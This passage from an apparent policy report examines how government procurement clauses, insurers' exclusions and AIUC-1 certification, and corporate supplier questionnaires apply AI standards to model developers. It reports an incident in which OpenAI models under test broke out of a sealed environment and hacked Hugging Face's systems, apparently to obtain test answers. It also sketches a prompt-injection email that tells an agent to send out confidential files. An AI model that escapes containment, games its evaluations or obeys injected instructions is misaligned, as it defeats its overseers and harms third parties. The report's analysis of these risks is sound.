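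Whether the clause binds the model's developer depends on how the 200-person company runs its document analysis tool. If the tool sends each veteran's file to the developer's own servers, the developer handles government data and the company must pass the clause on to it. If the tool uses a copy of the model at a cloud host, the host must accept the clause, but the developer probably does not have to. The developer probably also avoids the clause if the company downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, although the clause's rules on foreign control can still affect which model the company chooses. Will notes that GSA exempted fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and data, from the duty to pass on the foreign-control rules, but did not exempt models with only open weights.

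Two agencies can therefore use the same model and have very different claims on its developer. This is sensible for confidentiality but poor for safety, because the developer decides how the model behaves regardless of where the data goes. The final clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to give accurate and objective answers, but a reseller can only configure someone else's model, not train it.

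The rule also lets developers avoid federal terms by selling through hosts. This may matter less than it appears, because a host must still report weakened guardrails to the government and so has a reason to demand early warning from the developer. Large cloud companies also have far more bargaining power to get that warning than a 200-person contractor does. But the government's clause would not require the warning, so it would depend on a private agreement between the two companies.

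### Notices, tests and suspension

Under the final clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, the limits that developers and sellers build in to stop it from doing harm. The same deadline applies to changes that make outputs more biased, less truthful or worse in quality. In the March draft, the period began when the contractor identified the change. This gave sellers a reason not to test their updates, because a seller that never did would seldom have anything to report.

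The notice can also arrive after the change, so an agency's staff could use a system for several days before the agency learns that an update removed a safeguard. For larger changes, the March draft required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new model alongside the old one for 30 days with a major version, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the final clause to private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and a chance to test it.

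An evaluation period of this kind protects the agency without delaying anyone else. The developer can release its new model on schedule if it keeps the old one running for about a month, and the extra computing costs far less than a delayed release would. The clause therefore fits the prediction that buyers will obtain inexpensive terms more easily than terms that slow a developer down, but a single clause is weak evidence for it.

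The government may also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. This is a more direct check than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

However, the government tests against its own criteria, which it need not publish. Under the June draft, it could run assessments unannounced and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for penalising a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. This secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, but it also leaves companies without a specification to build to. The clause therefore allows for checking, the third of the four degrees of reach, without requiring the published standard that a check would normally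 use.

If the government dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Suspension is probably the clause's most powerful sanction because it puts future revenue from the contract at risk. The liability for removing a system is much smaller, since it is capped at 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. That could hurt a 200-person company, but a developer with Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026 would take in that much in about eight minutes.

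The contractor must also report its own material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The March draft instead applied the 72-hour deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents, which contractors had to report to both the federal cybersecurity agency and the contracting officer. Deadlines like these work best when someone else might discover the problem anyway, as victims often do after a data breach. A guardrail that fails one time in 500 may go unnoticed unless the contractor or the government is testing for it.

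### The White House memoranda

GSA wrote the clause within policies set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, governs how federal agencies buy AI, including competition between suppliers, rights over data and a preference for American products. GSA's March draft took its definition of American AI from the memorandum. M-25-22 binds agencies, so it affects suppliers only when an agency turns its requirements into contract terms.

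Robbins and colleagues describe a two-part test that M-25-22 uses to exclude common commercial products. Broadly, the memorandum does not cover a product that is widely on sale to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI, such as a word processor. GSA's final clause is stricter, since it expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. This difference affects how much AI use the rules cover, because many officials will first use a frontier model inside office software that their agency already has.

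A later memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, applies the executive order on unbiased AI to contracts for LLMs. Agencies have to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, in which the developer reports what a model can do and how it performed in tests. The leading developers already publish such documents, so the requirement changes little for them. It may do more to improve the information that resellers pass on to their customers. Neither memorandum requires suppliers to hold an AI certificate to win a contract.

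The executive order is still in force, which limited GSA's ability to remove the order's principles from the clause. Will reports that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was.

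### Purchasing texts elsewhere

European public bodies can choose whether to use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems sets stricter requirements for how a supplier works than the GSA clause does. The supplier must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation and allow the buyer to audit its compliance. A lighter version covers other systems. Both versions bind the company that signs the contract, which may not have trained the model.

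The EU clauses closely follow the AI Act's requirements. A supplier that accepts them is often agreeing to do what the law already requires or soon will, so the clauses are weak evidence of what public buyers would insist on without a law.

According to Covington, the Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud services that public bodies buy. GSA's March draft similarly banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. CGP objected to the ban in *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), and the final clause keeps some requirements on foreign control. Both governments seem more willing to use their purchasing power to decide who controls an AI system than to require a particular standard for managing its risks.

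In 2023, California's governor ordered state agencies to draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when writing purchasing guidelines for generative AI. Under the resulting rules, bidders disclose generative AI in their offers and the buying department assesses the risk. The framework influences the questions officials ask, but a supplier can answer them without adopting it.

IEEE 3119-2025, from the engineering association IEEE, is an AI standard for buyers. It sets out a process for public bodies to define the problem, prepare a tender, evaluate the proposed system and manage the contract. AI developers cannot conform to it because it contains no requirements for them, but it could still affect them indirectly. A city that followed it would ask harder questions before buying and would be more likely to notice if a supplier later broke a promise.

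### Whether officials use their powers

By early December 2026 the GSA clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, and many existing contracts still ran on older terms. Even a much older clause would not settle the main question, because most of these powers are optional. An official has to request the documents, commission an assessment or decide that a violation is serious enough to act on. Suspension would also deprive the agency's staff of a tool they rely on.

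Some who welcomed the final text worry about how officials will apply it. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Will that it still left officials some room to try to coerce vendors. Corynne McSherry, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Enforcement could therefore be selective as well as weak. An agency might ignore a lapse in safety testing but pursue a supplier whose model gave a politically awkward answer.

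Better evidence would come from records of how often agencies ran assessments, what they did about the notices they received, and whether any supplier changed a model as a result. Much of this may stay out of public view, because the March draft classed the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data and freed the government from any duty to disclose them. Interviews with officials, including those who buy AI for cities, can provide some of the missing information. The contract alone doesn't show whether an agency runs tests, since one that tests every update may have signed the same clause as one that has never run a test.

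## What insurers require and what they refuse to cover

An insurer that covers a model's user pays for the model's mistakes, while an official who buys an untested model seldom does. The insurer can require compliance with a standard as a condition of cover, charge compliant companies less, or exclude AI losses from its ordinary policies. An exclusion may send companies to a specialist insurer that requires a standard, but it doesn't by itself force them to follow one, because they can also go uninsured or drop the AI product.

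Some insurers already set conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about a client's AI governance before they offer cover, and Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers covering employment claims demand documented controls against bias, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026). These insurers seem to apply their own criteria, not a published AI standard. AIUC is the exception, as its product is the only one of the 14 AI insurance products and add-ons in Leung and colleagues' catalogue that they describe as tied to an audit.

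Discounts are harder to offer, because an insurer has to know how much a standard reduces claims. By spring 2026 AIUC and its competitor Armilla had been writing AI policies for less than two years, according to Leung and colleagues, and no AI product had a published loss history. CSIS lists losses that range from CAD 812, for false information from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. These losses are so different in kind that an underwriter can learn little about one from the other. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner encourage insurers to give certified systems lower premiums or restore their cover, so insurers probably don't do this widely yet.

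### Exclusions since 2025

Most ordinary business policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, but CSIS reports general agreement that they cover losses from it. Since 2025 many US insurers have asked state regulators to approve endorsements (amendments to a policy) that exclude AI losses from coverage. Most of these filings use templates from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is owned by the data company Verisk. The office is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.

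| Exclusion | Date | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| W. R. Berkley, general liability and other lines | Filed before Verisk's templates | Claims involving the use, deployment or development of AI |
| W. R. Berkley, form PC 51380 | Filed late 2025 | AI claims under directors', professional and fiduciary policies |
| AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others | Filed 2025–2026 | Varies; the state forms are not all public |
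| Verisk templates for general liability | In effect 1 January 2026 | Losses arising out of generative AI |
| Specialist insurers of design professionals | Renewals from January 2026 | AI-generated specifications, drawings and code |
| Verisk templates for AI agents | In drafting, July 2026 | Not yet published |

One of Berkley's filings excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this would let the insurer refuse a claim because the complaint mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

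In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of exclusion requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. The filings are therefore good evidence of what insurers fear, but much weaker evidence of how many businesses have lost cover.

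A blanket exclusion also gives clients no reason to follow a standard. Berkley's wording, as CSIS describes it, makes no exception for certified companies, so they lose as much cover as any other client.

### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market, as it stood in May 2026. They compared 55 threats, drawn largely from catalogues that security specialists maintain, with 26 insurance items: the 14 AI products and add-ons, six ordinary kinds of policy such as cyber and professional liability, and six exclusions. Three people independently used public documents to judge, for each of the 1,430 pairs, whether the item covers the threat, excludes it, is unclear about it or does not address it. They discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious answer when they could not resolve them.

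They found no public position for 969 of the pairs. Of the other 461, they coded 243 (52.7%) as covered, 127 (27.5%) as unclear and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. They then sorted the threats into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by several products | Hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, bias | Insurers can roughly estimate the losses, and clients mostly suffer them at different times |
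| Unclear | Staff using AI tools without approval; attacks that run up a company's computing bill | Older policies neither mention nor exclude them |
| Excluded by some insurers | Many of the same losses, when a client claims under an ordinary policy | Insurers choose not to pay, though others may |
| Outside conventional insurance | Lies about a company's use of AI; many companies' dependence on one model | The harm is deliberate, or it hits too many clients at once |

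Leung and colleagues coded a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even though the insurer might still refuse a claim under the policy, and they call their count of covered pairs an upper bound. They also gave each product equal weight, regardless of how many customers it has. AIUC's policy alone accounts for 44 of the 243 covered pairs. Verisk's templates, which any US insurer using the company's forms can adopt, account for only three of the 91 exclusions, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captures.

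A table reproduced by CSIS gives almost the opposite impression. It comes from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which adapted it from work by the broker Aon. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary lines of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The count overstates the gap in coverage, because a risk that one line covers and the other seven do not still adds seven exclusions. The two tables are compatible because Leung and colleagues counted specialist AI products, while Aon looked at the policies most companies already have.

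Cover also matches recorded incidents poorly. In a follow-up study, four members of the same team compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in a model's training data, but the team found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records probably undercount drift, because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. Still, insurers seem more willing to sell cover they know how to price than the cover companies most need.

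The unclear cases may matter most, because a company can believe for years that it has cover. If criminals use a fake video of a chief executive to get an employee to transfer money, an add-on for deepfakes might pay for the response to the attack, while cover for the stolen money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. Insurers call this kind of unclear cover "silent". A July 2026 report by AIUC and partners, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer that does not know it is covering an agent cannot ask the client to follow a standard for agents.

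Insurers that offer AI cover do not always ask for the most useful precaution. An agent is especially easy to exploit if it can read private data, takes in content from strangers and can send messages outside the company. An attacker could, for example, email it a hidden instruction to send back confidential files. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta", and the reliable defence is to remove one of the three. An insurer could check for the combination with a few questions. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly prices it, and they recommend that underwriters consider it when choosing clients and setting conditions.

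### Many policyholders, one model

Insurance works because most clients do not have accidents in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in any year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so modest reserves are enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 clients run the same model and that every claim comes from a fault in it. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one. Another 1,000 clients on the same model would double the loss without making it less likely.

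Hurricanes also produce many claims at once, but they have an outside cause and a measurable strength, so insurers can limit how much they cover in one region and pass the rest on to investors. A fault in a widely used model could come from an update, a security hole or a regulator's order to withdraw the model, and Leung and colleagues point out that there is no accepted measure of how severe such an event is. They regard this as the only new problem among the threats that conventional insurance cannot handle. None of the 26 items covers losses that add up across policyholders.

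Leung and colleagues compare six possible remedies and rank them by how soon each is likely to appear. Two already exist: developers' promises to defend customers against copyright claims, and the practice of keeping a second model in reserve. Captives, through which companies insure themselves, or mutual pools, through which they insure one another, would come next. Reinsurance pools (insurance for insurers), catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee would follow only after more data or a serious loss. A mutual could set safety rules for its members, but Leung and colleagues have in mind a mutual of businesses that use AI, so its rules would apply to those businesses. Trout instead proposes a mutual of frontier developers.

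An insurer with 1,000 clients that use the same model has good reason to want that model inspected. But the developer is not its client, and no contract gives the insurer the right to inspect. The insurer could charge more for policies that depend on a secretive developer, and if many insurers did so, the developer might lose customers. Leung and colleagues instead expect insurers to limit the total they will pay for one provider's failure, or to exclude such failures altogether. Either would protect the insurer without requiring the developer to do anything.

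### AIUC-1 as a condition of cover

AIUC provides the clearest link between an AI standard and an insurance policy. It offers up to $50 million of cover per client and, according to CSIS, makes certification against the AIUC-1 standard a condition of cover. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025).

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint, lists the requirements. For example, a company must give an agent access only to the data its task requires and keep each customer's data separate. It must test the system before significant changes, keep logs, tell users they are dealing with AI and write a plan for responding if the agent causes serious harm. Outside testers must check at least every three months for harmful answers, hallucinations and unauthorised actions. The certificate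 lasts 12 months. An internal agent with little access to data must meet fewer controls than one that talks to the public.

The regular tests are the most demanding part of the standard. Many companies switch models or change instructions several times a year, and an annual audit could miss a change that made the agent less safe. Testing every three months at least limits how long such a fault can last. The standard is weakest on the severe harms to society that frontier models might cause, because a company must only "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. It can apparently comply by describing safeguards, including ones that the model's developer built. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the areas of society and safety.

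Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the audit from the viewpoint of the first firm authorised to carry it out:

1. The company and its assessors decide which agents to cover, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards.
3. AIUC helps the company close them.
4. AIUC attacks the system with realistic tests, such as attempts to make it leak data.
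5. An outside auditor, such as Schellman, examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. It also helps the client prepare and tests the result. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not both advise and certify a client in this way. Schellman only assesses, and BSI audits the operational controls.

AIUC revises the standard regularly. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, refers to a release dated 15 July 2026. Under that release, a company must restrict an agent to approved tools, limit the rate or value of its transactions and record what it does. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. These controls matter especially for coding agents, which can run commands on a company's own systems. However, human approval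 of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, and a mechanism for people to intervene is optional, so a company could certify a highly autonomous agent without either if its other safeguards passed.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026 the voice-technology company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first to have an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers voice agents that answer calls, make sales and book appointments. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that the results gave insurers the evidence they needed.

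The announcement does not report how many tests the agents failed, what the policy costs, how much it pays or which insurers back it. In it, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that insurers trust the certificate enough to offer cover to companies that earn it. A good result therefore helps a company qualify for cover, but there is no public evidence that a better result gets it a lower price or a higher limit.

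There is also some doubt about whose agents the policy covers. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says it applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, but ElevenLabs encourages those customers to get their own certificates. It estimates that an agent on its platform starts up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks. That is short enough for certification to spread quickly, but it leaves little time for major changes to a product. ElevenLabs says the process strengthened the agent's security and safety, though it gives no before-and-after figures.

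ElevenLabs is the only AIUC policyholder that CSIS names. Intercom's Fin also has a certificate, which makes Intercom eligible for cover but does not show that it bought any. One named policy after a year of trading is weak evidence that insurance is spreading the standard. Insurers rarely publish client lists, so the true number of policyholders is probably higher.

### Whether AIUC-1 binds the model's developer

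AIUC-1 applies to a specific agent in the setting where a company uses it. AIUC argues in its submission that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has proper controls. That much is right, since a well-behaved model can still do damage if a company gives it the wrong permissions.

The main control concerning model providers is E006.1, on vendor due diligence. It requires the certified company, as the developer's customer, to have a process for checking the providers of its models. CompliancePoint lists the subjects of these checks as data handling, personal data, security and compliance. A frontier developer could satisfy many customers with one set of documents. The list does not include how the developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities or who can stop a release. Model cards and papers setting out who is responsible for what are optional.

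ElevenLabs makes its own voice models, so the certified company is also the developer of one component, but it does not train the most capable general-purpose models. AIUC-1 could bind a frontier developer directly if the developer certified an agent that it sells itself. The certificate would cover only that agent, however, and the developer could still offer the same model to thousands of other companies through an API without a certificate.

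AIUC's tests may also affect developers indirectly. If agents built on one model repeatedly failed tests that agents built on another passed, application companies would have a reason to switch. This would require AIUC to publish results by model, or customers to share theirs with each other.

### AIUC's interests

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which rated bonds for the companies that issued them and gave many of the bonds inflated grades. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, so they have reason to be strict.

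The reply is weaker than it sounds. Leung and colleagues class AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers pay the claims, so losses would fall first on those insurers. AIUC would suffer if they withdrew their backing, but that could take several years of bad results, during which AIUC would collect fees. The incentive would be stronger if AIUC's contracts made it share the losses.

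In its submission, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that reliance on a few assessors can create false confidence across a whole market, although it is one of those assessors. According to Fortune, AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Buyers comparing agents built on rival models should know this, although it does not show that AIUC favours Anthropic.

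### Retreat or reward

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and that it regulates by withdrawing cover. Most insurers are acquiring the right to refuse cover rather than telling companies which precautions would earn it. According to CSIS, the central problem is that an insurer cannot see which models a client runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million, too small to make up for a general withdrawal. CSIS wants the federal government to collect data on AI incidents, prepare to share the cost of catastrophes and license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

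Fathom, the non-profit that developed this model of independent verification, sponsored the research, which is a reason for caution about the last recommendation but not about the record of filings. CSIS also expects that exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals. The filings don't establish this, and an insurer that excludes too much risks losing clients to one that does not. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. Some evidence supports their view, such as the insurer CFC's addition of explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

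*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, OECD.AI, proposes that insurers instead require risk management in return for full cover, and perhaps charge less for better practice. It suggests they could use existing frameworks, such as the NIST AI RMF, rather than write their own. The essay predates the exclusions now in effect, but its proposal still applies. Insurers would pay fewer claims, and companies would be rewarded for managing their risks.

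The proposal's weakness is that insurers would have little proof that a client follows the NIST framework. The essay suggests that they review clients' documentation, test procedures and governance, but the framework has no certificate, and an underwriter with a few hours for each application would often be reading a company's description of itself. Tarnbrook's filed procedure would pass such a review. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, respondents said that insurers were remote from their clients' use of AI and collected little data about it. The NIST framework could therefore end up as a list of questions on an application form. AIUC-1 provides better proof because someone tests the product by attacking it, but the tests cost more, and a small insurer may not want to demand them from a client paying a small premium.

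Both sides want insurers to tie cover to good practice, but they differ mainly on whether insurers will do it unprompted. So far, most insurers have found it easier to file a template exclusion than to learn to tell careful clients from careless ones. An exclusion takes effect at the next renewal, while learning to judge an AI system may take years.

### Cover for frontier developers

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Kevin Kalinich, who works on such risks at Aon, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers even for ordinary lawsuits.

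The amounts of cover are small. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for the whole settlement, and CSIS describes the money as coming from the company's own balance sheet. Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay for certain losses however large they are.

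OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into captives, the insurance subsidiaries that Trout would bar from satisfying a mandate. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can have tax and regulatory advantages, but the parent still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance, and a reinsurer could set its own conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered paying future settlements from investors' money, which would involve no underwriter.

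CSIS does not report what OpenAI had to show insurers to get its $300 million in coverage. The insurers may have asked hard questions about safety, but they would still have had little bargaining power, because a policy of that size equals less than 0.3% of the cash Anthropic held in October 2026.

Directors' insurance might give underwriters more influence. It protects a company's directors when someone sues them personally, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses that its cost is rising. Directors have a more personal interest in this cover than the company has in a $300 million policy, because they could lose their homes. If these insurers asked whether the board followed a recognised standard, directors might press the company to adopt one. There is no public sign that insurers ask this, and Berkley's exclusion for directors' policies suggests that some would rather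 not cover the risk.

Insurers may also be unable to judge the models. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier systems because releases are restricted and public benchmarks are no longer informative. Anthropic, for example, limited access to its Mythos model as a safety measure because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The restriction also kept underwriters from examining a model they might be covering.

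An accident in July 2026 resembled the hypothetical escape Trout had described. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a flaw in the barrier, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. CSIS reported in August that OpenAI had not agreed.

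An AIUC-1 certificate would have been little help, since it covers agents in use and these models were in an internal test. The victim's own insurance might not cover the loss either. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber policies define a "user", because if the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

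## What customers write into AI contracts and supplier questionnaires

Most companies that depend on an AI system have a contract with its seller, though Hugging Face had none with OpenAI. These customers can ask about an AI standard before they buy, write it into the contract and check compliance afterwards. Suppose a bank wants to use Tarnbrook's booking agent to arrange mortgage appointments. The bank sends Tarnbrook a questionnaire, reviews the evidence, negotiates and signs a contract. It may audit Tarnbrook during the contract, and at the end it decides whether to renew.

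### The questionnaire

FS-ISAC is an organisation through which financial firms share security information. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) has a bank rate a purchase from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as its use of confidential data, before deciding how many questions to ask. Only the highest rating determines the questionnaire's length, so a product that scores 1 in four areas and 3 in the fifth gets the longest one.

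Tarnbrook's agent talks to customers, which puts it at the top level. By default, the bank asks at every level which underlying model the product uses and which other companies help to supply it. At the higher levels, it also asks how the supplier validates the model and manages changes. The bank therefore learns which frontier developer trained the model, but it puts its questions to Tarnbrook rather than to the developer.

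People from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard helped write the guide, and the group considered the NIST AI RMF when drafting the questions. The guide does not turn the answers into a risk rating, because each bank sets its own threshold. Tarnbrook cannot fail merely for ignoring AI standards unless the bank adds that rule itself.

Buyers in any industry can license a ready-made questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. Its *SIG EV Questionnaire* costs $7,000 a year and covers 21 areas, including AI and "Nth party management", which concerns the supplier's own suppliers. Its mapped standards include ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF (NIST AI 100-1). The 2026 edition added the reference to ISO/IEC 42001, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon*.

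A mapping pairs a question with the part of a standard on the same subject. It saves a certified supplier time, because documents from its audit may already contain the answer. But Tarnbrook could answer the same question from its own procedures, so the questionnaire refers to the standard without requiring it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) deals only with AI. A typical question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the supplier justifies its answers and gives evidence in a further section. The questions follow the association's AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the matrix as a catalogue of 247 control objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the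 NIST AI RMF among the catalogue's sources. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) describes a section in the latest version on the security of the model itself. Tarnbrook could answer much of that section only by repeating what its developer publishes.

In February 2026 the US Treasury published an AI risk framework for financial firms, which gives banks another source of questions for suppliers. It has 230 control objectives and follows the structure of the NIST AI RMF, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. One objective calls for firms to monitor the AI risks of their suppliers, "including monitoring contracts and contract compliance" (quoted in Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). The framework is non-binding, but ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in contract negotiations and regulators' examinations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*,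 2026). If so, part of the pressure on Tarnbrook will come from the bank's regulator.

Banks and asset managers already go further and write AI governance criteria into their requests for proposals, according to the compliance software company Theta Lake in FinTech Global's *ISO 42001 becomes new baseline for AI vendor trust*. Theta Lake also says that more than half of the vendors promoting AI features in one Gartner market comparison lack an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Those vendors are prominent enough for Gartner to rank them, so most of their customers evidently do not require a certificate.

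### The evidence pack

The bank then asks Tarnbrook to support its answers. Suppliers usually keep a pack of policies, test reports and any certificates, and send much the same pack to every buyer. Some publish it. Om_Vaiti (2025), writing for Microsoft, announced that the company had paired an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Microsoft 365 with the product's questionnaire answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry.

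A public pack gives the buyer fewer reasons to ask for anything else. Tarnbrook has only a few dozen contracts to cover the cost of a certificate, so it may not have one. The bank can then reject Tarnbrook, give it a deadline to get certified, or send its own staff to inspect. If the bank likes the product, it may accept Tarnbrook's written procedures instead.

### Microsoft's supplier programme

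Microsoft is stricter with its own suppliers. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to declare that it complies with a set of AI rules, called Section K, and to back the declaration with independent proof, either an assessor's report on Section K or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Microsoft's purchasing software enforces the rule. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline for its annual declaration, its status turns "Red" and Microsoft cannot process new purchase orders in the programme's scope. New suppliers cannot start work until they complete the process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. If Tarnbrook sold its agent to Microsoft without a certificate, it would have to pay an assessor and fix every problem before the assessor signed the letter. The programme therefore reaches the third degree, an independent check,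 and gives some suppliers a reason to change their practices.

| Instrument | Use of AI standards | Status of an AI certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Assessments questionnaire | Maps questions to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF | Useful evidence, but optional |
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | Its controls draw on both | Optional for answering; needed for the registry level that Microsoft 365 reached |
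| FS-ISAC guide | Its drafters considered the NIST AI RMF | Left to each bank |
| Microsoft supplier programme | Accepts ISO/IEC 42001 as proof | One of two acceptable answers |

The assessor's review is more demanding than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the assessor has to examine the work that the supplier does for Microsoft, while the certificate covers whatever scope the supplier chose. For information security, Microsoft requires a certificate that covers the service it is buying, and it tells suppliers not to submit one for a data centre. The guide states no matching rule for the AI certificate, though Microsoft's reviewers may still check its scope.

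Section K had 18 AI requirements in the Microsoft (2024) version and has 13 in the Microsoft (2026) version. The 2024 version included the requirement "Supplier must have Red Teaming of AI Systems" (adversarial testing), and suppliers had to address the vulnerabilities it exposed before deployment. The 2026 version dropped the red-teaming requirement. However, Microsoft extended its requirement for independent proof to all companies that develop or deploy AI systems for it, as Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) explains. The previous version had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 specifically for "sensitive use" AI, according to the compliance company Drata.

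More suppliers now need an outside check, but the check no longer has to establish that anyone tested the product by attacking it. This fits the prediction that requirements will spread more easily if they are cheap to meet. Schellman describes the revision mainly as consolidation, which is partly right, because suppliers must still document their defences against known attacks, keep a plan for rolling back a faulty system and state how long the rollback would take. But they can write most of this down without running a new test.

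As written, the programme also covers frontier developers. Microsoft's examples of AI systems include "large language models" and "general purpose AI models", and a company that provides one to Microsoft counts as a "publisher". Microsoft has not disclosed whether it puts OpenAI or Anthropic through the same process as its other suppliers. If it does, a developer with a certificate could satisfy Section K by uploading that certificate. None of the 13 requirements mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

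Not all large buyers focus their supplier terms on AI management. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), for example, requires suppliers to run an information security programme and review it at least once a year.

### What frontier developers promise

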